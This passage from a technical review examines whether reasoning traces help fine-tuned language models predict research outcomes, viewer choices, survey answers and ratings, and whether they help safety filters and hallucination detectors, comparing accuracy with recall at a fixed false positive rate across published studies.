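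The results support the narrow conclusion that Qwen3 learned to forecast from thousands of known outcomes, and that its accuracy differed little whether those outcomes were used as labels or as rewards. On the Wen test, two of the four reward-trained models were more accurate than the label-only model and two were less accurate. On the study's own test, all four were less accurate.

### Stronger models without fine-tuning

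Larger models gain more from reasoning on this kind of task, but the gains are modest. GPT-5 scored 57.65% on the study's own test at low reasoning effort and 61.10% at high effort. Adding three solved examples to the prompt changed these scores by less than a percentage point, so it did not replace training on thousands of pairs.

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a harder version of the task. The models had to predict how much an idea would change the score of a working machine-learning solution. Bansal and colleagues then ran the experiments and analysed 269 ideas. They evaluated the predictions using R², the share of variation that predictions and outcomes have in common.

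Raising the reasoning level from lowest to highest increased R² from 0.35 to 0.49 for Claude Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. R² changed little for the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Under a simple statistical model, someone who always runs the top-ranked idea can expect to get a fraction √R² of the best idea's advantage over an average one. For Opus 5.5, more reasoning would raise that fraction from 59% to 70%.

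These experiments compare less reasoning with more, and none of the models answered directly. They show that a strong model's written reasoning can contain useful information about research outcomes. The traces available to Qwen3 may have been too few or too poor.

### Citation forecasts from models trained to reason

In *ForeCite*, Hull and Bihlo (2025) tested whether a model that has already learned to reason is a better starting point for fine-tuning. Their models read a biomedical paper and predict how many citations it will receive per month. A small added layer, called a linear head, turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into this prediction, without the model writing anything. Hull and Bihlo first trained this layer alone and then fine-tuned it together with the model.

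Hull and Bihlo compared two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, with versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning traces. Whenever the training set was at least 4% of their corpus of over 900,000 papers, the original models' predictions correlated slightly better with real citation rates. They suspect that the reasoning training had overwritten some of the background knowledge that helps predict citation rates.

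The evidence for this is weak because each experiment was run only once and the differences were small. Alibaba had already specialised the 7-billion-parameter model in mathematics, so that comparison is between two kinds of reasoning specialist. No model wrote any reasoning at test time, so the result shows how reasoning training affects the weights but doesn't measure the gain from doing so.

### The missing cells

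The reasoning gain can be calculated only for the prompt-only row of the Qwen3 grid, because no other row has scores in both columns. Mule and colleagues ran every model trained on traces or by reward with thinking on. If they had also run the reward-trained models with thinking off, they could have checked whether those models needed their traces. The models might have lost very little performance without them, given the nine-token responses and the verdicts in the opening words.

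The most important missing result is the label-only model's score with thinking on. The 63.43% measures how well fine-tuning on labels works with direct answers, but without the missing result we can't tell whether reasoning would have raised or lowered that score. Comparing it with the reward-trained models doesn't answer this, because their weights differ too. The test would have been easy to run, since Qwen3 has a switch for thinking and the fine-tuned model already existed. Studies of viewers' choices and survey answers, in the next section, did test label-only models with reasoning.

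## Predicting viewers' choices, survey answers and ratings

When a model predicts what a person will choose or say, the right answer is what that person chose or said. Two people with the same history can act differently, so even perfect reasoning would get some cases wrong. This differs from predicting which of two research ideas works better, which an experiment can settle.

### Play or skip

Ziabari, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment*, wanted a model that could judge Netflix's recommendations before any viewer saw them. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 50 events from a viewer's history, the time and device, and one row of recommended titles, and had it predict whether the viewer would play something from that row or skip it. If a viewer played a title from the fourth row, that row was labelled a play and the three rows the viewer had scrolled past were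 labelled skips. Netflix's system had already picked all the titles to suit the viewer, so the skipped rows look much like the played ones.

Ziabari and colleagues compared SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and SFT followed by DPO. DPO trains the model to prefer one of two outputs for the same input. Each method had a label-only version and a version with reasoning traces from a larger model. They ran every resulting model with a direct prompt and with a reasoning prompt.

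The results are reported only as relative lifts in macro-F1 over a single baseline, the untrained model answering directly. If the baseline score were 0.50, a lift of 12.23% would mean a score of about 0.56. Because all the lifts share this baseline, the reasoning gain is the difference between two lifts, as a percentage of the baseline score.

| Training | Desired output | Direct answer | With reasoning | Reasoning gain |
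|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | – | 0.0 | +4.21 | +4.2 |
| SFT | Label | +12.23 | +11.09 | −1.1 |
| SFT | Trace and label | −15.84 | +11.35 | +27.2 |
| DPO | Label | +28.37 | +20.40 | −8.0 |
| DPO | Trace and label | +23.35 | +23.56 | +0.2 |
| SFT, then DPO | Label | +30.58 | +19.41 | −11.2 |
| SFT, then DPO | Trace and label | +25.74 | +32.19 | +6.5 |

Reasoning at test time helped the untrained model a little and lowered the score of every model trained only on labels. It helped every model trained on reasoning traces, though in one case by only 0.2. Each trained model did best with the kind of prompt it had seen in training, which suggests that a mismatch between training and test formats explains much of the pattern.

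The best model, at +32.19%, used reasoning and came within 0.1% of a Netflix neural network that uses hand-built features. Its lift over the untrained model is about 27% when both reason. But the label-only model with the same training reached +30.58% without writing any reasoning, so most of the improvement came from training on what viewers did, and the reasoning traces added little. With SFT alone or DPO alone, the label-only models were slightly ahead when each model used its own format.

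### How often the model predicts "play"

The worst result in the table, −15.84%, comes from the model that was trained on traces and then had to answer directly. Ziabari and colleagues see signs of overfitting to the task. The two prompts also require different answer words. The direct prompt asks for "Yes" or "No", while the reasoning prompt asks for a brief analysis followed by "Play" or "Skip", so the model had never trained on the words it had to answer with.

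With that prompt it predicted "play" 10.66 times as often as "skip", although the data contained equal numbers of both. Such a bias lowers macro-F1 by itself. If someone guesses at random and says "play" in a share q of cases, the expected score on balanced data is approximately

macro-F1 = ½ × [q / (q + ½) + (1 − q) / (3/2 − q)].

The table applies this formula to the ratios that the study reports, and compares a random guesser's lift with the model's.

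| Model and prompt | Plays per skip | Guesser's macro-F1 | Guesser's lift | Model's lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct | 3.01 | 0.466 | 0 | 0 |
| Untrained, reasoning | 0.79 | 0.498 | +6.8% | +4.2% |
| SFT on labels, direct | 1.79 | 0.490 | +5.0% | +12.2% |
| SFT on traces, direct | 10.66 | 0.396 | −15.0% | −15.8% |
| SFT and DPO on traces, reasoning | 1.05 | 0.500 | +7.2% | +32.2% |

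A guesser who became as biased as the SFT model trained on traces would lose about as much as that model did. The untrained model's gain from reasoning is also no larger than a guesser would get from the same change in bias, so reasoning may have made the model less inclined to say "play" without helping it tell the two outcomes apart. The gains after training on labels and after DPO are too large to be explained by a change in bias. The comparison is rough because the untrained model's actual score is unknown.

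More elaborate reasoning prompts didn't solve the problem. When one prompt asked the untrained model to analyse the viewer's habits by time of day and recent activity, the model predicted 34 plays for every skip and scored 28.83% below the baseline. Asking for arguments on both sides almost removed the bias, but raised the score by only 0.76%.

### Good arguments for both outcomes

Ziabari and colleagues propose that reasoning is unreliable on this task because a model can argue plausibly from the same evidence both that a viewer will play a row and that the viewer will skip it. They call this bidirectional rationalisation. To show this, they asked a larger model to justify both outcomes for 1,246 rows. They then discarded every pair of arguments in which either one misdescribed a title, invented an event in the viewer's history or attributed an unsupported trait to the viewer. This left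 960 pairs (77%).

In one example, a viewer had recently watched light-hearted titles but had a longer history of watching intense romance and drama. The argument for "play" relied on the recent titles, and the argument for "skip" relied on the longer history. The viewer skipped the row, but neither argument contained a false statement.

Ziabari and colleagues trace 916 of the 960 disagreements to four familiar trade-offs in recommendation, alone or combined:

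- recent viewing or long-term taste;
- the viewer's whole range of tastes or just one of them;
- popular titles or niche ones;
- new kinds of title or familiar ones.

The viewer's history doesn't show which consideration will matter that evening. Checking facts can't remove this uncertainty, so the paper distinguishes it from hallucination, where a model invents facts.

The experiment shows that good arguments exist for both outcomes, but it doesn't show that the model's own choice is arbitrary. The larger model was told to defend each side, which can often be done well even when the answer is clear. A better test would sample several predictions for each row without assigning an outcome, and count how often they disagree.

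### What preference training adds

In SFT on traces, the model sees one good argument for each row, always for the outcome that occurred. It could probably write such an argument already, yet most of the loss comes from the argument's words. No training example shows that an equally fluent argument for the other outcome would have been wrong.

DPO supplies that information. For a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻, it minimises

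loss = −log σ(β × [log (p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x))]).

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is a fixed copy from before DPO, β is a constant and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss falls when the preferred output gains probability relative to the rejected one. In the Netflix study, both outputs are arguments based on the same viewing history and written in similar language, so raising the probability of fluent arguments in general does little to reduce the loss. To reduce it substantially, the model has to learn which considerations tend to go with the outcome that occurred.

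This is a reasonable account of why DPO on traces beat SFT on traces, by 23.56% to 11.35%. However, it doesn't explain why DPO also beat SFT by 28.37% to 12.23% when the outputs were only labels. With two possible labels, raising the probability of one already lowers the probability of the other. If a and b are the logits of the right and wrong labels, and a₀ and b₀ their values before DPO, the losses become

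SFT: −log σ(a − b)

DPO: −log σ(β × [(a − b) − (a₀ − b₀)]).

Both losses push a − b upwards, so SFT on labels also learns from the wrong answer. DPO's advantage may come from β, the starting point or training settings such as the learning rate. It can't come from paired arguments, because the label-only models were trained without them.

In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage for preference training in models that judge which of two chatbot responses is better. They trained a critic model to write a reasoning trace for any verdict, then had it write one for the opposite of the judge's verdict, so that each pair had one trace for the right verdict and one for the wrong verdict. They then trained the judge on these pairs with a combination of SFT and DPO.

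On RewardBench, a standard test for such judges, Llama-3-8B scored 74.8% after SFT on correct traces and 83.2% after training on the pairs. For Qwen2.5-7B the scores were 79.8% and 83.3%. Huang and colleagues conclude that learning from negative examples is critical. But SFT on labels alone, with no reasoning, gave Qwen 83.5%, which is as good as training on the pairs. It gave Llama only 54.6%, so it was much less reliable across models. With GRPO, which trains by reward, Qwen reached 85.3% and Llama 84.1%.

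### Survey answers

In a survey experiment, researchers show different versions of a text or image to different people and compare their answers to the same question. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, collected 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 such experiments. A language model predicts each answer from the participant's demographic profile, what the participant saw and the question. In one question, participants rate their first reaction to an electric car on a scale from 1 to 5.

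They used two metrics, accuracy and Wasserstein distance. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error, with each error divided by the length of the scale, so higher is better. Wasserstein distance measures how far the predicted answers would have to move along the scale to match the distribution of real ones, so lower is better.

The two metrics can conflict. In an example from the paper, ten men of the same age answer the same question, five with 0, two with 1 and three with 2. A model that always predicts 1 has an accuracy of 60%. A model that draws its answers at random in the group's exact proportions has an expected accuracy of only 54%. Kolluri and colleagues care more about the distribution, since an experiment compares groups rather than individuals.

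Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-14B were trained on 170 experiments and tested on the other 40. The reasoning traces came from GPT-4o-mini, which was given the participant's real answer.

| Adaptation | Answer | Llama accuracy | Llama distance | Qwen accuracy | Qwen distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | direct | 70.3% | 0.219 | 72.9% | 0.205 |
| Prompt only | reasoning | 69.8% | 0.174 | 72.7% | 0.166 |
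| SFT on answers | direct | 69.1% | 0.153 | 69.5% | 0.151 |
| SFT on traces and answers | reasoning | 67.5% | 0.165 | 67.6% | 0.164 |
| DPO on answers | direct | 72.6% | 0.185 | 74.0% | 0.181 |

When they answered directly, both untrained models did slightly worse than guessing evenly across the scale, which would give a distance of 0.203. Reasoning clearly improved their distance but hardly changed their accuracy. SFT on answers improved the distance further. On both metrics, models trained on traces did worse than those trained on answers. Fine-tuning on answers seems to have provided all the benefit that reasoning gave the untrained models, and more.

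The result was different when the test questions came from experiments that the model had partly seen in training. In one such test, Kolluri and colleagues held out a quarter of the conditions, such as different versions of a text. Llama's distance was lower after SFT on traces than after SFT on answers (0.063 versus 0.077), but its accuracy was also lower (71.9% versus 74.2%). They found the same trade-off for unseen questions.

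One possible explanation is that sampled reasoning spreads out a model's answers, which can improve the distribution while making individual predictions less accurate. That would fit the results on partly familiar experiments, but not those on new experiments, where the distance also got worse. Kolluri and colleagues report a single run of each model, so small differences may not be reliable. They also didn't test reasoning in the models trained on answers, so the table gives a reasoning gain only for the prompt-only row.

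### Traces from a model that knew the answer

GPT-4o-mini was told to write each trace as if it did not yet know the participant's choice. In the paper's example, a very conservative participant gives the electric car a 1. In the trace, GPT-4o-mini mentions a preference for fossil fuels, doubts about climate change and the price of $40,000. If the same participant had answered 4, it could have written about the car's range and acceleration instead. Because GPT-4o-mini wrote the trace to explain an answer it already had, the reasons it gave may have had nothing to do with the participant's choice.

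This is a problem for training because the known answer determined which reasons appear in the trace. A model can learn to write such explanations and to infer the answer from them. At test time, however, it has to decide which answer to argue for, and the traces contain only the result of that decision. The Netflix traces have the same weakness, since the larger model was also given the outcome it had to justify.

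Models can also rationalise in their own reasoning. In an experiment in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal activations to push its answer to a sports question towards "yes". The answer changed, and the model's reasoning now included the claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. A fact-checker would catch that claim but would miss most of the wrong arguments in the Netflix data.

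Reasoning traces written with knowledge of the answer can still be useful. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict Amazon shoppers' next click or search. Their data contained 230,965 actions from 31,865 sessions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a reason for each action after seeing it. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real action exactly, including the words of a search.

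Adding the traces raised accuracy from 16.67% to 17.26% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 14.17% to 15.84% for Mistral-7B and from 9.31% to 15.77% for Llama 3.2 3B. On a second dataset, Qwen improved from 32.04% to 35.14%.

At test time, though, the models trained on traces also received Claude's explanations of all the shopper's earlier actions in the session, while the other models received none. Part of the gain may come from these explanations rather than from the reasoning the models wrote themselves.

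Lu and colleagues also tested whether models could predict if a session would end in a purchase. The Llama model's F1 score was 4.73% without traces and 33.99% with them, a relative gain of over 600%. About 14% of all sessions end in a purchase, so predicting a purchase every time would score about 24%. The model without traces must have missed almost all the purchases, so the relative gain makes the improvement seem larger than it is.

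Lu and colleagues say they couldn't easily test the reasoning-trained models without reasoning, because the models produce the reasoning and the action in separate turns. They suggest using think tags in future so that the same model can run with or without reasoning.

### Expected scores and TRACT

The case for reasoning is stronger when a model has to rate a text on a numerical scale. Ordinary SFT treats the possible ratings as unrelated words. If the correct rating is 1, it penalises a model equally for putting the remaining probability on 2 or on 5. A model can instead combine its probabilities into an expected score:

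ŷ = Σ y × p(y | x), with y running from 1 to 5.

Suppose two models both give the correct rating of 1 a probability of 0.6. The first puts the other 0.4 on a rating of 2, so its expected score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. The second puts it on 5, so its expected score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6. The ordinary loss is −log 0.6 for both, or about 0.51. The squared error of the expected score is 0.16 for the first model and 2.56 for the second, because 5 is further than 2 from the correct rating.

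Regression-aware fine-tuning (RAFT) trains a model to minimise this squared error. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, extended it to models that reason. Their model first writes a trace s, and the expected score then uses p(y | x, s). For a correct rating y*, the loss is

loss = λ × (ŷ − y*)² − log p(s, y* | x),

where λ sets the weight of the squared error. The last term is the ordinary SFT loss for the trace and rating.

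TRACT trains a model in two stages. In the first, the model learns from about 100,000 examples with traces and ratings written by GPT-4. In the second, this model writes its own trace for each training example. Chiang and colleagues discard its ratings and pair its traces with GPT-4's ratings. They then train a fresh copy of the original model on these pairs.

They tested the resulting judges on four datasets. The table shows the average correlation with the reference ratings for Mistral-7B.

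| Training loss | Traces in training | How the model gives its rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | direct, one rating | 0.488 |
| Ordinary | GPT-4's | reasoning, one rating | 0.557 |
| RAFT | none | direct, expected score | 0.623 |
| RAFT with reasoning | GPT-4's | reasoning, expected score | 0.556 |
| Ordinary | the model's own | reasoning, one rating | 0.521 |
| Ordinary | the model's own | reasoning, expected score | 0.617 |
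| RAFT with reasoning (TRACT) | the model's own | reasoning, expected score | 0.650 |

Training with GPT-4's traces was better than training without traces under the ordinary loss, but worse under the regression-aware loss. With the regression-aware loss, only the model's own traces helped, raising Mistral's result from 0.623 to 0.650. The same comparison for Llama 3.1 8B gave 0.642 and 0.675. Switching Mistral from ordinary label-only training to RAFT improved its result by 0.135, five times as much as adding its own traces did.

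Chiang and colleagues also examined why GPT-4's traces worked poorly. On the training examples, the first-stage model had a typical error of 0.12 rating points when it read GPT-4's trace and 0.63 when it wrote its own. It had learned to predict ratings from traces that were better than those it could write. One would expect the same problem with traces from a model that knows the answer. After the second stage, the error was 0.45 with either the training traces or new ones.

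GPT-4 rated the quality of the model's own traces at 4.50 out of 5, lower than the 4.78 it gave GPT-4's traces. The second stage more likely helps because the model learns how reliably its own traces indicate the true rating. If its enthusiastic traces go with a true rating of 5 half the time and 4 the other half, the best score after such a trace is 4.5. Learning this should counteract score polarisation. Averaging over several traces also hardly changed TRACT's results, while it improved those of a model with ordinary training.

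The benefit of reasoning appeared mainly on unfamiliar material. On the test set that came with the training data, Mistral's correlation was 0.932 with RAFT and 0.931 with TRACT. On a set of multi-turn conversations, it was 0.483 with RAFT and 0.555 with TRACT. GPT-4 supplied the training ratings, so these results are weaker evidence about human judgement than they might seem. Chiang and colleagues also didn't run the label-only models with reasoning or the TRACT models without it.

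### Inferring how a rater might have thought

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, used human ratings of stories, student essays, news summaries, translations and chatbot responses. Few datasets record why a person gave a rating, so the researchers asked reasoning models to fill in the missing thoughts. Unlike GPT-4o-mini in the survey study, these models did not see the human rating. The models rated each text 16 times, and the researchers kept the first reasoning trace whose final rating matched the human one.

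This makes a trace less likely to be a justification of an answer the model already knew, but some traces may have reached the right label by luck, as some GPT-5 traces may have in the forecasting study. On a five-point scale, a model that picked ratings at random would match the human rating at least once in 16 attempts for 97% of the texts.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a version of Qwen3 that DeepSeek had trained on its own reasoning traces. They measured how well the model's ratings agreed with people's using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two raters rank all the texts in the same order and around 0 if their rankings are unrelated. Averaged over eight rating tasks, τ was 0.197 before fine-tuning, 0.191 after fine-tuning on ratings alone and 0.281 after fine-tuning on traces and ratings. The improvement over the original model was statistically significant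 on five of the eight tasks, but τ fell from 0.275 to 0.048 on rating how engaging a story was.

In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared these traces with explanations from a model that had seen the human rating. They used each kind to write clearer rating guidelines for four large prompted models. The traces led to a higher τ for stories (0.380 against 0.330) and news summaries (0.188 against 0.172), and a slightly lower one for chatbot responses (0.370 against 0.376). Both sets of new guidelines did better than the original ones on all three tasks. Explanations written with knowledge of the rating can therefore contain useful information about what people value, but Zhang and colleagues didn't use them to train a model in this experiment.

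The comparison between ratings and traces is the clearest evidence here for reasoning fine-tuning, but the model had already learned to reason before answering, and fine-tuning it on bare ratings removed that step. Zhang and colleagues don't report the original model's score when answering directly, so 0.191 could still be an improvement over it.

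## Safety filters and hallucination detectors

A safety filter reads what people write to a chatbot, or what the chatbot writes back, and blocks anything harmful. Most messages are harmless, so a filter that wrongly blocks even a few per cent of them inconveniences many people. Developers therefore tend to set a limit on false alarms and then measure how much harmful text the filter still catches, which accuracy doesn't show. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026), an Apple study that first appeared in October 2025, found that the same fine-tuned classifier was more accurate with reasoning but caught much less harmful text when false alarms were held to a fixed limit.

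### Two tasks and eleven models

In the safety task, a model labels a user's message or a chatbot's response "Safe" or "Unsafe". In the hallucination task, it reads a question, a retrieved document and an answer, and decides whether the document supports the answer ("PASS") or not ("FAIL"). Chegini and colleagues used nine test sets for safety and six for hallucinations. The six hallucination sets make up HaluBench, which has 15,000 samples, according to Patronus AI's documentation page *Research paper*.

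Five of the models were ordinary prompted models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Three were reasoning models not trained on either task: QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The last three were fine-tuned. For safety, Chegini and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on a dataset that *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced. For hallucinations, they used Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B, which Patronus AI built from Llama 3.

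To force a direct answer, they added the opening of a reply after the prompt, up to the point where the label belongs, and read the logits of the two labels there. In the reasoning mode, they let the model finish its reasoning before adding the same opening and reading the same two logits. On Qwen2.5-32B, the two labels together held over 99% of the probability on average, so ignoring all other tokens loses almost nothing.

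### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

For a safety filter, the two quantities are

false positive rate = safe texts flagged / all safe texts

recall = unsafe texts flagged / all unsafe texts.

A higher threshold lowers both recall and the false positive rate. To find the recall at a 1% false positive rate, an evaluator raises the threshold until at most 1% of the safe texts score above it, then calculates the share of unsafe texts that still score above it.

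At the default threshold of 0.5, the fine-tuned safety model classifies 80.6% of the test texts correctly with reasoning and 76.9% without it. But reasoning lowers the number of unsafe texts it catches when few false alarms are allowed. Given 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe texts, the model with reasoning would catch about 769 of the unsafe texts at the default threshold and raise 153 false alarms. If the developer allows only 10 false alarms, the threshold has to rise, and the model catches 138. Without reasoning, it catches 400 under the same limit.

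These rates are averages over the nine test sets, weighted by size, with a separate threshold for each set. A filter that uses one threshold for all its traffic might do worse in either mode. The table gives the same two metrics, in per cent, for some of the models.

| Model | Task | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | Recall at 1%, direct | Recall at 1%, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
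| Llama-3-8B, prompted | Safety | 80.0 | 77.7 | 31.8 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | Safety | 76.9 | 80.6 | 40.0 | 13.8 |
| QwQ-32B | Safety | 80.4 | 80.6 | 31.7 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, prompted | Hallucination | 67.2 | 73.1 | 29.0 | 20.9 |
| Lynx-8B | Hallucination | 71.9 | 83.0 | 46.5 | 35.4 |
| Lynx-70B | Hallucination | 76.4 | 86.5 | 55.9 | 52.7 |
| QwQ-32B | Hallucination | 81.4 | 85.8 | 51.8 | 39.2 |

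The study has 19 such comparisons, counting each model once per task. Reasoning raised average accuracy in 16 of them and lowered average recall at 1% in all 19. The Lynx-70B figures call for some caution because the model's recall on FinanceBench, one of the six sets, is identical to Lynx-8B's at every threshold, which looks like a copying error.

### Why accuracy rose

The accuracy gain from reasoning on the safety task is partly due to the choice of threshold. AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe text scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, doesn't depend on the threshold. For the fine-tuned safety model, it is 0.884 with direct answers and 0.855 with reasoning. The direct scores rank the texts better overall, but 0.5 is a poor threshold for them.

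On OpenAI's moderation test set, the model classified 66.6% of texts correctly without reasoning and 81.4% with it, although AUROC was higher without reasoning (0.950 against 0.921). The published rates imply that, without reasoning, the model flagged more than a third of the safe texts. Raising the threshold until it flagged only 5% of them would increase its accuracy to about 89%. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, the same change would raise accuracy without reasoning from 86.7% to about 94%, compared with 92.6% for reasoning at the default threshold. Finding such a threshold requires some labelled examples, as does keeping any filter to a fixed false positive rate.

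In hallucination detection, unlike safety filtering, reasoning improves the overall ranking and makes only the top of it worse. It raises AUROC from 0.843 to 0.876 for Lynx-8B and from 0.889 to 0.921 for QwQ-32B. The model has something to work out in this task, because it must check each claim against a document. On DROP, where the questions often require counting or arithmetic over a passage, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 54.7% to 80.4%.

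### How reasoning polarises the scores

To see how a score forms, Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each token, added the opening of the label and read the probability of "Unsafe" at that point. One of the texts was a harmless request for the script of a one-minute YouTube video about making money with AI tools. The October 2025 version of the study identifies the model as the prompted Llama-3-8B, not the fine-tuned one. Its probability moved as follows:

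1. Before any reasoning, it was 9%.
2. While the trace described a creative project that uses AI tools, it fell to about 0%.
3. Right after the word "However" it jumped to 37%, and then it swung widely while the trace complained of missing context.
4. When the trace turned to people who might fall for scams, it passed 90%, and it ended at 99%.

The request stayed the same, so the trace alone changed the score. The score for the message "Hey, I have a query" likewise rose from 0% to 99% after the trace raised the possibility that a harmful request would follow.

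Chegini and colleagues then averaged these curves over many false alarms and found a steady rise on both tasks, including in the fine-tuned safety model. They conclude that reasoning systematically inflates confidence in errors. The averages don't fully support this conclusion, because a text only counts as a false alarm if its probability ends above 0.5, so any curve that starts below that has to rise. To support it, they would need to compare these curves with those for texts the model got right.

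On the safety task, reasoning corrected 705 of the 1,095 false alarms that the prompted Llama-3-8B raised in direct mode, and added only 63 new ones. But it also let through 998 unsafe texts that the direct mode had caught, and caught just 45 that the direct mode had missed. In total, reasoning fixed 750 of this model's errors and introduced 1,061, although Chegini and colleagues use the corrected false alarms to illustrate how reasoning raises accuracy.

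As Na (2026) points out in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on the order of the scores. Score polarisation therefore doesn't lower it by itself. If reasoning turned every 0.6 into 0.96 and every 0.7 into 0.97, the same texts would clear the threshold set for that rate. Recall falls when a mistaken trace raises a safe text to 0.99, above many unsafe ones, because a strict threshold then has to rise past all of them.

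An extreme case makes the size of the effect clearer. Suppose that all scores after reasoning were exactly 0 or 1. No threshold could then separate one flagged text from another, and the only way to meet a stricter limit would be to drop flagged texts at random. With a default recall r, a default false positive rate f and a limit α below f,

recall at α = r × α / f.

For the fine-tuned safety model, this gives 76.9% × 1 / 15.3, or about 5%. The measured 13.8% is better, so the scores after reasoning still contain some useful ranking information, though far less than the direct scores.

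Wrong labels in the test sets distort the results through the same arithmetic. If 2% of the texts labelled safe were really unsafe, a perfect filter would seem to catch only half of the unsafe texts at a 1% limit on false positives. When Liu and colleagues had three annotators recheck the errors of their own 8-billion-parameter model, its F1 on harmful prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9 with the corrected labels. The annotators saw the model's explanations and rechecked only its errors, so the correction probably favours the model, but some of the original labels must have been wrong.

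### CovidQA

Polarised scores do little harm when the model's verdicts are accurate enough. On CovidQA, one of the hallucination datasets, QwQ-32B with reasoning wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the supported answers at the default threshold. Its recall at a 1% false positive rate was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. K2-Think, the DeepSeek model and the two larger Qwen2.5 models also did better with reasoning on this dataset.

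At the tighter limit on false positives, Lynx-8B did worse with reasoning, reaching 57.4% compared with 68.8% without it. At a limit of 3%, it did much better with reasoning, reaching 93.6% compared with 75.0%. Its default false positive rate with reasoning was 4.2%, so meeting the tighter limit required a much stricter threshold than meeting the 3% limit.

The title of the October 2025 version stated that reasoning "can hurt" recall. The published title drops the "can", but the CovidQA results fit the earlier wording better.

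### What fine-tuning changed

Compared with the prompted Llama-3-8B, fine-tuning changed the scores by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Task and fine-tuned model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | Recall at 1%, direct | Recall at 1%, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, Llama-3-8B | −3.1 | +2.9 | +8.2 | −15.7 |
| Hallucination, Lynx-8B | +4.7 | +9.9 | +17.5 | +14.5 |

Fine-tuning improved hallucination detection on both metrics, with and without reasoning. For safety, it made the reasoning mode more accurate but much worse at a strict limit, while direct answers became less accurate but better at that limit.

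In earlier cases, a model often did worst in the format it had not trained on, so the safety model's training format matters. According to the study's appendix, Chegini and colleagues trained the model for three passes over about 127,600 examples, each with a reasoning trace. They report no version trained on labels alone. The direct answer was therefore the unfamiliar format, so a format mismatch can't explain why direct answers did better at the strict limit. The mismatch may well explain their lower accuracy, since a model that has always seen a trace before the label could easily flag too much when the trace is missing.

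The training traces may explain the drop of 15.7 points. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct labels in advance and had it write the traces, which averaged 3.6 steps each. Like TRACT's first-stage model, which learned from GPT-4's traces, the safety model may therefore rely too much on its own weaker traces at test time. Nobody has tested this explanation for the safety model, and Chegini and colleagues don't offer one.

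Lynx also learned to reason before its verdict, but its recall with reasoning rose. Familiarity with the test may explain part of the rise, but familiarity with the four sources known to be in Lynx's training data isn't the main cause. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025), a comparison of hallucination detectors, lists those four of the six HaluBench sources as CovidQA, PubMedQA, DROP and FinanceBench, and omits Lynx's results on them. Chegini and colleagues included them. But the pattern is almost the same on HaluEval, which is not among the four and supplies about two thirds of the test items. Recall at 1% rose there from 30.2% to 43.5% with reasoning and from 39.7% to 55.6% without.

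### Averaging the two modes

The most successful remedy in the study is to run a model both ways and take the mean of the two scores. On the hallucination task, QwQ-32B got these results, in per cent:

| Score | Accuracy | Recall at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 81.4 | 51.8 |
| Reasoning | 85.8 | 39.2 |
| Mean of the two | 86.0 | 58.0 |

Averaging the two scores works because reasoning produces polarised scores, close to 0 or 1. Suppose that reasoning gives both a supported and an invented answer a score of 0.99 for "FAIL", while the direct scores are 0.20 and 0.80. The means are about 0.60 and 0.90. Any answer that reasoning flags with near-certainty has a mean of roughly 0.5 or above, and any that it clears with near-certainty has a mean of roughly 0.5 or below. The verdict at the default threshold therefore depends on the reasoning, which preserves its accuracy, while the direct scores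 determine the order among the flagged answers, which is what a strict limit needs. If the reasoning is already being run, adding the direct score takes little extra computation because it needs only a single pass.

Chegini and colleagues write that averaging the two modes consistently matches or beats the better one. This holds for the averages on the hallucination task, where the DeepSeek model rose to 55.9% from 51.3% with direct answers alone. It does not always hold on the safety task, where averaging changed the five prompted models' recall at 1% by between −3.1 and +1.3 points compared with direct answers. They report no averages for the fine-tuned models, including the safety model with the largest gap.

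### Asking for certainty

Another remedy is to tell the model to answer "Unsafe" only if it is, for example, at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, that instruction raised recall at 1% with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. The instruction must have changed which texts score highest, because only making the model stricter would lower all the scores together and leave this metric unchanged. Direct answers gained less from such instructions but generally still had higher recall than answers with reasoning.

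One-sided traces also explain only part of the problem. When Chegini and colleagues had the prompted Llama-3-8B list reasons for both labels before deciding, its recall at a 1% false-positive rate on AegisSafetyTest rose from 15.9% to about 21%, still well below the 44.0% it reached with direct answers. The published rates imply that this test set has only 127 safe texts, so the 1% limit allows one false alarm, and a single unusual text can change the result substantially.

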